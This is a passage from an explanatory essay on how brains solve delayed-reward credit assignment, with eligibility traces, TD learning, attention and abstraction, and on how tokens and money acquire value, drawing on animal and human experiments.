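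*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same trade-off with a baby who grabs at a bottle and succeeds on the third try. Each attempt takes about a second. A much shorter trace would vanish before the milk arrived, and a much longer one would strengthen the two failed attempts nearly as much as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds, when there were still hardly any measurements.

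An eligibility trace can be strongest some time after the event that produced it. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) models a chain of chemical reactions in which each stage feeds the next. With *n* stages and a decay rate α, an event *s* seconds ago leaves a trace proportional to *sⁿ⁻¹e⁻ᵅˢ*, which peaks (*n* − 1)/α seconds after the event. With six stages and a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the peak comes at ten seconds.

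In one test, an artificial neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits, with a new image every 0.2 seconds and a delayed error signal. Ordinary traces worked up to a delay of two seconds, or ten images, and failed at four seconds or more. Cascades kept accuracy high up to ten seconds, or fifty images. On a harder task, a simple version of the video game Space Invaders, the cascades reached at best half the score of a perfect memory. A cascade also has to be tuned to a particular delay, whereas praise may come a day or a month later.

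Engineers have not found a general solution to the problem of delayed reward either. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, compares learning rules that use only information available at each connection with a standard method that stores the network's whole recent history and works backwards through it. None of these rules handles longer delays than the standard method, which needs more memory and computation as the delay grows.

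### Seconds in the striatum, minutes in the hippocampus

In the theory that Gerstner and colleagues review, a synapse (the junction between two neurons) sets a chemical flag when both neurons are active together. The flag alone does not change the connection, but if a further signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the flag fades, the connection strengthens.

The striatum's window of 0.3 to 2 seconds comes from *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), in which researchers used light to control the dopamine and the ordinary input separately. They measured the growth of the spine, the small bump on a neuron that receives the input. Gerstner and colleagues put this result beside experiments on other regions, counting each delay from the end of the paired activity:

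| Region | Signal | Delay at which connections still strengthened | Delay at which they did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nucleus accumbens (striatum) | Dopamine | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Visual and frontal cortex | Noradrenaline | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

A related flag, which helps make a synaptic change permanent, lasts about an hour. So the brain has longer traces than those in the striatum, but none of these would last overnight.

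Most of these measurements come from slices of brain tissue. In intact animals, according to *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, connections from the cortex to the striatum strengthened when a reinforcing signal came one second after the paired activity, but not two seconds after.

Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, looked for the same limit in behaviour. Mice heard a half-second tone and got a drop of sweetened water at various delays, 180 times in one session. They learned to lick at the tone if the water came up to one second later, but not two seconds later. Blocking an enzyme in the nucleus accumbens that the synaptic change needs stopped the learning, but blocking it in the prefrontal cortex had no effect. The limit stayed at one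 second when the researchers replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the inputs to the nucleus accumbens.

Animals learn across longer delays in other tasks, especially those that involve approaching a place. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a series of events can build up a trace, and that other regions or working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a short time) can cover longer gaps. But none of these experiments measured a trace for an abstract idea, and the analyst's delay is nearly two million times longer than the one-second limit.

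### Filling the gap with intermediate steps

TD learning passes value back from step to step, so no single trace has to last three weeks. The analyst might write the idea down, draft a page, see that it works and show it to a colleague who nods. If each step already has some value, it can reward the step before it.

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied how mice learn which of their movements triggers dopamine. A wireless sensor sorted each mouse's spontaneous movements into more than 30 types, and a laser stimulated its dopamine neurons whenever it made one chosen movement. Within 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice were making that movement more often. At first they also made more of the movements that resembled it or came just before it, and only later did they narrow down to the chosen one.

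The researchers then required the mice to make two movements in order, with any delay and any other behaviour allowed in between. Of 15 mice, 14 learned to perform the sequence often. Those that had naturally made the two movements far apart took longer to learn, and their performance tended to jump once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. The mice refined the second movement before the first.

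This shows credit moving backwards in stages, but the mice succeeded partly by shortening the delay. A person can sometimes do the same by showing a draft to their manager the same afternoon, but this is harder when the reward is a promotion decided once a year.

Intermediate steps also do not always reinforce what leads to them. In *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Encodes the Trace Period during Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning*, Wanat, Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) trained rats with two sounds, one followed by food after a 5-second gap and the other after a 55-second gap. In well-trained rats, dopamine rose at the first sound and fell at the second, although food always followed both. The rats checked the food tray more and more during the longer gap, which shows that they had learned that delay too.

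A TD model would explain the fall as disappointment, since the second sound means a longer wait than usual. If so, when quicker rewards are common, promising a distant reward could discourage whatever came just before the promise. For example, the analyst might find "we'll consider this at your annual review" worse than no comment.

### Recalling the cause when the reward arrives

The delay doesn't matter if the analyst remembers her idea while her manager is praising it. Recall sets *x* back to 1 for the idea's features, so their traces are at full strength when the dopamine arrives. In the example above, the idea would gain 1 instead of nothing.

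Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, looked for this kind of recall in 20 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In some blocks the outcome came from the choice they had just made, and in others from the choice before that, so they had to choose again before learning the result of the first choice. A message on the screen told them which rule applied.

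Participants mostly credited the correct choice under both rules, though less precisely when another decision intervened. When the outcome followed directly, the researchers could tell which shape had caused it from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus when the participant saw the result. They could not do this when a decision came in between. In that case, the lateral frontopolar cortex, an area at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice whose outcome was still to come. The clearer this information was on one trial, the more clearly activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus indicated the cause when its outcome appeared on the next.

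The pattern fits the idea that the brain keeps a choice "pending" and retrieves it when the result arrives. But it is only a correlation, and participants had to hold just one shape in mind across one other decision. Nobody keeps an idea in mind through three weeks of other work, so the analyst would have to retrieve it from long-term memory. Her manager could help by saying what the praise was for.

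When a reward comes late, credit goes to whatever the person remembers as the cause, which may be wrong. If an analyst has an idea in the shower but later remembers it as the result of a long weekend of work, she will learn from praise for the idea to value long weekends of work.

### Working out the consequences

A person who knows what leads to what can judge an idea without having attached a value to it. Psychologists call this model-based planning. The analyst may know that her manager hates long documents and that a pleased manager recommends people for promotion. When she gets another long report, she can follow these links and conclude that shortening it is a good plan. This knowledge doesn't have to fade like an eligibility trace, so the delay between the idea and the reward matters much less.

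Witkowski and colleagues found that participants in the gift-card experiment planned their choices by combining probabilities and points, and did not rely on a stored value for each shape. The number of points for each card changed at random on every trial, so a stored value would soon have been out of date. Suppose one shape leads to the bookshop card with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and both otherwise lead to the café card. If the bookshop card is worth 50 points and the café card 20, the first shape is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 points and the second 26. If the cards' points swap on the next trial, so do the values of the shapes.

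Planning does not remove the credit problem, because the analyst still has to learn which actions lead to which outcomes. If she wrongly believes the praise was for the new typeface, she will plan to change more typefaces. The plan also needs an outcome that already matters to her, such as her manager's approval.

### Scoring a thought while it is in mind

Byrnes proposes that the brain judges a thought at the moment a person has it. The cortex settles on a thought, such as "I'll cut this to five pages and show my manager". In his model, short-term predictors, mainly in the striatum, estimate what the thought is likely to lead to, even if the person is only imagining it. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with its own information, such as hunger or pain, into an overall judgement of good or bad, which he calls valence. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought persists,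 grows stronger and can begin to control behaviour. If it is strongly negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

Byrnes points out that textbook reinforcement learning makes reward depend only on the learner's situation and actions, whereas on his account it also depends on what the animal is thinking. Suppose that staring at the forty-page report has a value of 1, and that the idea of the short version brings to mind a delighted manager, which has a value of 6. With a discount of 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4. This error occurs while the idea is still in mind, well within the striatum's window. The praise that comes three weeks later only confirms or corrects the prediction that this manager likes short reports.

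People can also use the score to choose between ideas they have one after the other. Byrnes gives the example of someone who thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead. He argues that the two thoughts can't occur together because they would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons, so each has to be judged in turn. He cites recordings from the hippocampus suggesting that rats at a fork in a maze imagine one path and then the other.

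The rat recordings are evidence that animals consider options in sequence, but they provide little evidence about whether the brain scores abstract thoughts. Byrnes presents his model as his own view, not as the consensus of neuroscientists. In the model, predicted approval can reward the analyst's idea only if some predictor has already learned what her approving manager looks like and the steering subsystem treats that prediction as good.

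### Which part of the thought gets the credit

The analyst's idea was short, it was her own, it involved a spreadsheet, and it came to her in the shower. She would learn very little if a prediction error strengthened all these features equally, but attention could narrow the credit to fewer of them.

Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, tested this with 25 people. On each trial, participants chose one of three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these categories mattered in each game. One item in that category, such as a wrench, brought points 75 percent of the time, and the others did so 25 percent of the time. The rule changed with each new game, every 25 trials. On average, participants had worked out the rule by the end of 11.3 of their 25 games.

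The researchers measured attention on every trial by combining eye movements with brain activity specific to faces, landmarks or tools. They then fitted models in which attention could affect choice, learning, both or neither. In the model with both, the value of a picture and the learning rule were:

$$V = \sum_d \phi_d\,v_d \qquad\qquad v_d \leftarrow v_d + \eta\,\phi_d\,(r - V)$$

Here *v_d* is the value of the picture's item in category *d*, *φ_d* is the share of attention on that category, *r* is the reward and η is the learning rate. Suppose all values start at zero, η is 0.3, and someone gives 70 percent of their attention to the tool, 20 percent to the face and 10 percent to the landmark. A reward of 1 raises the tool's value by 0.21, the face's by 0.06 and the landmark's by 0.03. If attention were spread evenly, each value would rise by 0.1.

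This model predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 participants. Its estimates also matched value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and prediction errors in the striatum better than the other models' estimates did. Value in turn seemed to guide attention. The category that people attended to most contained the item with the highest learned value on 61 percent of all trials and 72 percent of those where their attention was most focused.

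Leong and colleagues measured attention but did not control it, so their experiment alone can't show that attention causes the learning. Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, found that people learned which response went with a stimulus only for the features they attended to. Reward can also shape attention. In *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making*, animals used rewards to learn what to search for among distractors, through a process much like ordinary reinforcement learning. How attention changes during learning may vary, though. *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* inferred attention from animals' choices and found that it changed quite differently than it did in Leong and colleagues' participants.

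Learned attention can be hard to redirect. According to *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting*, many people struggle when a previously irrelevant kind of feature starts to matter. A model that learns only the values of features does not reproduce this difficulty.

### Value and the making of categories

The analyst's lesson will be most useful if she applies it to every overlong document, which requires grouping situations by the features that matter and ignoring the rest. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) studied a small version of this by having 33 people learn which fruit a cartoon character preferred. The character varied in colour, mouth direction and stripe angle, and in each block of trials two of these three features determined the answer.

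A learner could treat all eight combinations as separate cases or ignore the irrelevant feature and learn only four. The second strategy, which Cortese and colleagues call abstract, is faster, and it best explained 212 of 449 blocks. Most participants started with the eight-case strategy, and most had switched to the abstract one by their last block. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when people used the abstract strategy.

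A second experiment tested whether value could cause the change. In the scanner, 22 of the participants tried to make a disc on a screen grow and earned money when it did. They did not know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one particular feature, such as a colour. Afterwards they each did 16 more blocks of the fruit task. The abstract strategy best explained 123 of 176 blocks (70 percent) when the rewarded feature was relevant to the rule, and 90 of 176 (51 percent) when it was irrelevant.

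This is good evidence that attaching reward to a feature makes people more likely to build a category around it, but how they do so is still unclear. The researchers' model of a brain that runs several strategies at once and favours the most reliable explained the choices less well than the simpler models did. "Abstract" here means only ignoring one of three visible features. The experiment shows that value can help people select among features they already perceive, but not that it can create a concept like "promotion".

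### Credit that goes to the wrong feature

People give credit to features even when they know the features are irrelevant. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two colours to win coins. Each colour's chance of paying drifted over time, and the colours appeared on random sides. The researchers told participants that side did not matter and required them to score perfectly on a quiz about the rules before starting.

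The test used trials that offered two colours, neither of which had appeared in the previous trial. The last coin should then have had no effect on which side a person picked. Yet the 504 people in the first experiment were about 4 percentage points more likely to pick the same side again if it had just paid. Presenting the task as a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves did not remove the effect, nor did three days of practice in a second group of 158. It also appeared when side mattered and colour was irrelevant. People who showed it more strongly earned smaller bonuses.

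People with less working memory showed the effect more strongly. An earlier study, *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, had found the same pattern for the choice of response key. Ben-Artzi and colleagues conclude that giving credit to features is partly automatic. Participants learned mostly from the colours, and the effect is small, but knowing the right answer did not fully prevent it.

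This kind of mistake can easily happen with rank. Suppose the analyst becomes "head of reporting" in a new team. At the first meeting she introduces herself by her title, and a colleague who is warm to everyone smiles and listens closely. His friendliness gives her a reward of 10, and the title contributes nothing. Both the title and the colleague are new to her, so both start with a value of zero.

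The table applies Leong and colleagues' rule with a learning rate of 0.4. In one version she divides her attention equally between the title and the colleague, and in the other she gives the title 80 percent. At the third meeting, the colleague is absent, nobody else is friendly, and she gives the title all her attention.

| Meeting | Title (equal attention) | Colleague (equal attention) | Title (80% of attention) | Colleague (20% of attention) |
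| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, colleague present | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2, colleague present | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 3, colleague absent | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

If she attends equally to the colleague and the title, he becomes more valuable to her than the title after one meeting without him, but if she focuses on the title, it takes three such meetings. If she had known him for years and fully expected his warmth, ordinary TD learning would have produced no prediction error, and the title would have gained no value.

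The ways of bridging a delay lead to different mistakes. Suppose a woman gives her title when she introduces herself, then tells a joke, and someone smiles at her. A short eligibility trace would credit whatever she was thinking about a second or two before the smile. That would be the title if the smile followed her introduction, but the joke if the smile came after that. Value that spreads from step to step would carry the error further back, so that applying for promotions would also come to seem attractive.

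If she learns by recalling the meeting that evening, what gets the credit depends on how she explains what happened. Remembering that the colleague was just as friendly to an intern would shift the credit from the title to the colleague. Planning would respond fastest, because the memory would immediately change what she expects a title to bring. However, Ben-Artzi and colleagues' results suggest that the title would keep some of its stored value even after she understood her mistake.

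Byrnes's account implies that the mistake could also reinforce itself. Once "I am head of reporting" scores well, the thought will come to mind more often and stay longer. She is then more likely to be thinking of her title when the next pleasant thing happens, and the title will get some of the credit for that too.

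## How tokens and money acquire value

Researchers can give monkeys something like money in the form of tokens, which are objects or marks that have no use of their own but can be exchanged for a reward. By changing what tokens buy, experimenters can study how a worthless object comes to motivate work.

### Poker chips and grapes

In the 1930s John Wolfe, working at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a slot machine that gave them a grape for each chip. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), the chimpanzees at first found the chips less interesting than toys. Once the chips bought grapes, the animals scrambled for them and stole them from one another. Wolfe also scattered brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the chimpanzees grabbed these as eagerly as the chips, but within a few days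 they learned the difference.

Wolfe then had the chimpanzees lift a weighted handle to earn chips. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, and did no work for slugs. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once but stopped if he had to wait an hour, while Moos and Bimba worked for chips that they couldn't spend until the next day. An eligibility trace in the striatum could not last that long, but a chip that already has value can reward the lift immediately.

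This work, like the pressing that rats and mice did for a light or a tone, doesn't by itself show that the chips had value of their own. Some details suggest the animals were thinking of the grapes. Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes, lifting 18 pounds each time, and he nearly always made at least 100 lifts when he started with no chips. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he made 13 lifts. He can't have been tired, since he hadn't worked yet. If each chip had a fixed value, the thirty-first should have been as attractive as the first.

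The chimpanzees also took their current needs into account. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) describe a test in which Wolfe kept three of them without food or without water for 16 hours, then let them choose between chips that bought peanuts and chips that bought water. They generally chose the chips that matched their need. In another test, a yellow chip bought a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. A chimpanzee called Bula was buying grapes when the experimenter put a white rat beside her. She edged around it, picked up a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped onto the experimenter's back. This is only an anecdote, but it seems much more likely that Bula knew what each chip bought than that she just liked chips in general.

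### Tokens on the hospital ward

Hackenberg (2018), in *Token reinforcement*, traces the token economies of psychiatric hospitals back to Wolfe and Cowles, who used poker chips with chimpanzees in the 1930s. The best-known early example is Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*. They wanted patients to do things that were useful or necessary for life on the ward. As rewards, they chose activities that patients often did when free to choose. The tokens filled the delay between the work and the reward.

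According to Hackenberg, patients earned tokens for vocational tasks and for looking after themselves, and three times a day they could exchange them for things like cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the site. The Behaviorist Book Club, summarizing the study, reports that the patients' daily living skills improved quickly, declined when the tokens stopped, and recovered as soon as the tokens came back. Other hospitals adopted the method, as did schools, prisons and clinics. Schoolchildren could exchange their tokens for sweets, toys or privileges.

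The decline suggests that the patients had not come to value the tasks for their own sake, or not enough to keep doing them without tokens. It doesn't show whether they valued the tokens for their own sake, because the staff had stopped handing them out. The staff could have tested this by closing the shop but still giving out tokens. The tokens also may not have been the only reward, because a nurse who hands one over usually gives the patient some attention too.

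### Tokens that buy many things

A token that buys only grapes should lose its appeal once an animal has had enough grapes. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1953 that money avoids this problem because it is paired with many different rewards. Such a conditioned reinforcer, called a generalised reinforcer, should keep its power even when any one need is met.

Suppose that food is worth 10 to a hungry animal and 1 to a full one, and water is worth 8 to a thirsty animal and 1 to one that has just drunk. The value of a food token falls from 10 to 1 after a meal. A token that buys either food or water is worth whichever the animal would choose, so its value falls only from 10 to 8 if the animal is still thirsty. If a token bought a thousand things, its holder would almost always want at least one of them.

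This calculation assumes that the animal knows what the token buys, which makes the token a means to an end. Skinner's explanation did not require such knowledge because, as Lea and Webley point out, he thought association alone gave the token its power. If so, the token's value would be something like an average of the rewards that had come with it, and would stay the same even when the animal wanted nothing the token could buy.

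Early attempts to demonstrate generalised reinforcement produced weak, short-lived effects. DeFulio and colleagues blame the method, because the supposed reinforcer was a brief signal that ended before the reward arrived. Tokens stay in view until they are exchanged, so the researchers let pigeons earn green tokens that bought food, red tokens that bought water, and white tokens that bought either.

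Tan and Hackenberg (2015) built on this experiment by measuring how much work pigeons would do for each kind of token as the work required per token increased. Demand was strongest for food tokens, then generalised tokens, then water tokens. The pigeons also used generalised tokens as substitutes for the other two. A pigeon that planned its exchanges should have valued generalised tokens at least as much as food tokens, since it could exchange them for food. If their value were instead an average of food and water, it would fall between the two, as it did. This result fits Skinner's idea better than planning, though details of the procedure could also explain the order.

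The results also cast some doubt on whether a single number can describe a reward's strength. The measures of demand did not consistently predict how much work the pigeons would do before stopping, or how fast they would work, when each successive token required more work than the last. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, a review of 31 experiments, describes more recent studies that compared tokens with direct rewards in people, with the aim of designing better token economies.

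### What a token is worth before it buys anything

In *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Motivation to Earn Symbolic Reinforcers*, Burk, Taswell and colleagues (2024) modelled how tokens motivate an animal from moment to moment. Five rhesus monkeys earned tokens, shown as circles on a screen, by choosing between pictures. Each block of 108 trials used four new pictures, worth +2, +1, −1 and −2 tokens. A chosen picture changed the monkey's total by that amount 75 percent of the time and otherwise left it unchanged. The total could not fall below zero.

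To start a trial, the monkey looked at a spot in the middle of the screen for half a second. Two pictures then appeared, and it chose one by looking at it for another half-second. If it looked away too early or failed to choose, the trial restarted with the same pair. After every four to six trials, each token disappeared in exchange for a drop of juice, and the monkey started again with no tokens. The monkeys had restricted access to water and could not decide when to exchange their tokens.

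If a researcher used the Rescorla–Wagner rule here, the reward *R* would be the number of tokens gained or lost. The rule could then describe how a monkey learns which picture is best, but it would take the value of the tokens for granted. Burk and colleagues instead treated the task as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with certain probabilities. They defined each state by four things: the number of tokens, the number of trials since the last exchange, the stage of the trial, and how often the monkey had seen that pair of pictures. The value of a state is:

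$$u(s_t) = \max_{a}\left[\,r(s_t,a) + \gamma \sum_{j} p(j \mid s_t,a)\,u(j)\right]$$

Here *r* is the juice the monkey receives immediately, *p* is the probability that action *a* leads to state *j*, and γ is the discount factor. The sum is the average value of what comes next, and "max" means the monkey takes the best available action. Because *r* is zero everywhere except at the exchange, all the value in the model ultimately comes from juice. The researchers set γ to 0.999 because it fitted the monkeys' behaviour best, which means the monkeys hardly discounted later juice.

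Suppose a monkey that knows the pictures has three tokens and is starting the sixth trial since the last exchange, so it is certain to be paid at the end. The best choice in each pair leads to this much juice on average:

| Pair of pictures | Drops expected after the best choice | Change from before the pictures appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2 with any other | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5 | +0.625 |
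| +1 with −1 or −2 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75 | −0.125 |
| −1 with −2 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25 | −1.625 |

There are six equally likely pairs. Three include the +2 picture, two offer +1 as the best choice, and one offers only losses. Before the pictures appear, the monkey can expect 3.875 drops on average. Later exchanges add about the same amount to every figure, so the table leaves them out. A pair whose best picture is worth +1 is slightly worse than expected, even though the monkey will probably gain a token. With almost no discounting, the last column is nearly the same as the TD prediction error.

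The monkeys took time to learn the pictures, so the researchers estimated from each monkey's choices what it currently believed. In one example, the estimated probability that the +2 picture would bring two tokens rose from 0.24 after three viewings of a pair to 0.52 after 16. With these estimates, the model predicted choices about as well as the simpler Rescorla–Wagner rule did. The correlation between average predictions and the monkeys' actual choices was 0.987 for the model and 0.990 for the rule.

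Its advantage was that it could also be used to predict how willingly the monkeys worked. The researchers compared the state values with three kinds of behaviour:

- **Starting a trial.** All five monkeys looked at the central spot sooner when the value of the state was higher. They were slowest just after an exchange, when they had no tokens.
- **Choosing a picture.** The monkeys chose faster when the pair was worth more, and when its appearance had raised the value of the state more.
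- **Giving up.** The monkeys aborted more trials when the value was lower, and most often when both pictures meant losing tokens. The change in value when the pictures appeared made no clear difference.

The number of tokens mattered most for how quickly the monkeys started a trial, but the other features affected their behaviour too. For example, in the model, having no tokens is worse from the fourth trial onwards, because an exchange might come while the monkey has nothing to exchange, and it would have to wait for the next one.

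Burk and colleagues argue that the tokens took on some of the motivating power of rewards. If juice were the only reinforcer, they reason, the monkeys should have been quickest to start just after drinking it, but they were slowest then. However, a monkey that wanted only juice would also work faster as the next juice reward got closer and larger, and it might pause after drinking for other reasons. The result therefore shows that tokens affect motivation through the juice they can be exchanged for, but not that monkeys want tokens for their own sake.

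The aborted trials are harder to explain as a pursuit of juice. The same pair came back immediately, so giving up only delayed the next juice, and Burk and colleagues acknowledge that their model would never predict this. Perhaps the monkeys disliked the loss of tokens in itself. They may also have lost interest when the prospects were poor.

The model also doesn't explain how a monkey first learns that tokens lead to juice. It starts with a complete map of the task, including the rules of exchange, and repeatedly applies the equation to every state until the values stop changing. Burk and colleagues say it is still unclear how value passes from juice to tokens in the brain. In earlier experiments, monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum or the amygdala had only subtle problems with this kind of task.

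### Money in the brain scanner

Brain scans show that money activates some of the same regions as food. Burk and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Brian Knutson's group in which the nucleus accumbens became active when people anticipated larger sums of money. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe, replying to Lea and Webley, describe scans of people who craved food after missing one or two meals. The craving activated the dopamine system and the orbitofrontal cortex, much as drug addicts' anticipation of a dose does. The hypothalamus became more active in people who had fasted for 36 hours. Ordinary appetite may therefore resemble the desire for money more than it resembles starvation.

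Ascoli and McCabe suggest that people with plenty of food eat because they are addicted to it, and that scarcity explains why neither food nor money seems to satisfy people for long. But money is too recent for its own scarcity to have shaped the brain, so people could at most have inherited a response to scarce goods in general.

The overlap between the brain regions that respond to food and to money does not show how money got its value. The brain could well use the same regions for both even if it valued money only for what it buys, because it would still need to compare a banknote with a sandwich. It would probably also use them if it had come to value money for itself. A scan also averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, so separate groups of neurons for food and money could look like one. Recordings from single dopamine neurons would not settle the question either, since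 in Schultz's monkeys these neurons fired in much the same way for apple and for juice.

Lea and Webley cite a 2004 experiment by Samuel McClure's group as evidence that money is more than a tool. People in the experiment could earn credit at an online bookshop, and the prospect of immediate credit activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, although the books would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, the brain should have treated the credit as a delayed reward. But temporal-difference (TD) learning predicts an immediate response even if money is only a tool, because the prediction error comes at the earliest sign of a reward. Scanning people before and after a new token became exchangeable, and again after it stopped being exchangeable, would be more informative.

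### Money as a tool and money as a drug

Lea and Webley contrast two explanations of the desire for money. According to Tool Theory, people want money only for the goods and services it can buy. According to Drug Theory, money also acts directly on some motives without providing the benefit they evolved to secure.

Their idea of a drug is very broad. It includes saccharin and the cardboard disc that a male grayling butterfly will pursue as if it were a female. They call erotic writing a "cognitive drug" because it arouses people only if they understand it, and they put money in the same category.

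Some of what people do with money is hard to explain if it is only a tool:

- **Perception.** Children tend to overestimate the size of coins. British adults remembered coins from before the currency went decimal as larger than identical coins with their new names, which inflation had since made less valuable.
- **Money illusion.** People respond partly to the number on a price or payslip and not only to what it will buy. If a salary rises from £30,000 to £30,900 while prices rise by 5 percent, it buys only what £29,429 would have bought before, but the rise may still be pleasing.
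- **Attachment to particular forms of money.** When a coin replaced the British pound note in 1983, the press was hostile, and people spent the coins faster than they had spent the notes.
- **Gifts.** Young adults in Britain felt that it was wrong to give their mothers money as a present, though a book token of the same value was much more acceptable. As a tool, money should be the better gift, because the recipient can buy anything with it.

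The evidence is mixed. People lose interest in a currency very quickly once it can't buy things, as Tool Theory predicts, but some keep a few old notes. Lea and Webley conclude that money is both a tool and a drug, though they admit that a more elaborate Tool Theory might explain all the evidence.

"Money as Tool, Money as Drug" (Lea and Webley, 2006) classes Skinner's and Allport's theories as drug theories, because both men thought that money's appeal could become separate from its use. This makes the category less helpful for explaining how money gets its value, since it would include both a value learned through association and an inborn instinct that money happens to trigger, which would develop in quite different ways.

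Lea and Webley favour explaining money's value by inborn instincts. They suggest that humans evolved a motive to trade, which grew out of the exchange of favours between unrelated people, and that money can satisfy this motive even when a trade brings no gain. Children's love of handling and exchanging small objects may also contribute.

Natural History's article describes Trader, a monkey at the San Diego zoo who offered visitors stones and bits of straw for peanuts. A psychologist later gave him coloured chips that bought different foods. When he had eaten plenty, he sometimes handed over chips that bought nothing, or chips that bought bread, which he would not eat. The article suggests that he liked trading for its own sake. But his trades had long brought him peanuts, so he could have learned to enjoy trading without any instinct for it.

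In reply to Lea and Webley, the philosopher Joseph Agassi argued that money represents a range of options, and that people want the options more than the money. Wanting to keep many options open has older biological roots than money, and wanting power may too. The psychiatrist George Ainslie agreed with Lea and Webley that money has an emotional value beyond its uses but doubted the instincts they proposed. He asked why an instinct for exchanging favours or playing with objects should make coins look bigger.

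Ainslie himself argues that pleasant emotions fade if people can have them whenever they like, so people attach them to events that are rare and hard to bring about. Money suits this purpose because it is real, scarce and useful. He mentions acquaintances who were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified, because they enjoyed winning. He also notes that a predictable income loses its emotional value but stays just as useful. TD learning makes a similar prediction about a routine salary.

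Another reply, *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), objected that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to tell us much about money, since it doesn't apply clearly to sex, food or even drugs. It also pointed out that problem gamblers seem to be motivated in the same way as drug addicts, so no metaphor is needed.

### Where money differs from tokens

Tokens are a good model of money that people earn and soon spend, but a weaker model of savings. Moos worked less when he already had chips, and Burk and colleagues' monkeys lost all their tokens at every exchange. But the rich households in Carroll's surveys went on saving. Generalised reinforcement explains why money still appeals to someone who has just eaten, but not why rich people want more money when they have no plans for what they already have.

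Agassi's point about options may partly explain why unspent money keeps its learned value. Such money may still be useful every day, because it protects its owner from disaster and lets them turn down a bad job. A balance left in the bank for forty years could keep producing relief or a sense of freedom. This would not explain a miser who feels no safer for having more. Lea and Webley cite clinical evidence linking hoarding and miserliness to obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the extreme cases may have a different cause from ordinary saving.

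Money also differs from tokens in how its value adds up. *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations* (Beran and Parrish, 2021) describes an experiment with ten capuchin monkeys that had learned to exchange one kind of token for one piece of food and another kind for three. The monkeys chose between one three-piece token and a set of one to five one-piece tokens. Only four consistently got the most food. Four others preferred the three-piece token even when they could have had four or five one-piece tokens, and the remaining two preferred the larger number of tokens even when it was worth less food.

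In a similar test, two of four chimpanzees showed some ability to add up token values, but none of the capuchins did. The animals that failed seem to have attached value to a type of token, or to a large number of tokens, without combining the two. Human adults routinely work out that two ten-dollar bills are worth more than sixteen quarters. They can also judge a sum they have never seen or owned, such as £3,140,000, by doing arithmetic instead of relying on past rewards.

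Wolfe's chimpanzees learned what a chip was worth by using it. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* found that macaques could learn the value of tokens by watching people. People can also learn the value of a new banknote by being told.

Money depends on trust. A chimpanzee only had to learn that a machine worked. When Wolfe made the machine pause for several minutes before delivering a grape, Moos shook it. Trader would usually make one or two payments in advance, but if the psychologist kept accepting them without giving him peanuts, he screamed and beat the floor with his heels. Both animals were reacting to a reward that had not arrived. But a person who hears that their government is about to print money to cover its debts can lose faith in its banknotes while every shop still accepts them.

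Economists disagree about where this trust comes from. Some hold that money must be backed by something people already want, such as gold. Others think a government gives its money value by accepting it for taxes. In prisoner-of-war camps, cigarettes became money and traded for more than they were worth to smoke, so even useful money got part of its value from the expectation that other people would accept it. A learned value could store the results of past exchanges, but it would not include this expectation about other people.

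According to Lea and Webley, people in Latin American and African countries with decades of high inflation lost interest in acquiring their own currencies but still wanted dollars. They had evidently learned to distrust a particular issuer without losing their desire for money in general.

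## Why the genome cannot simply point at a learned idea

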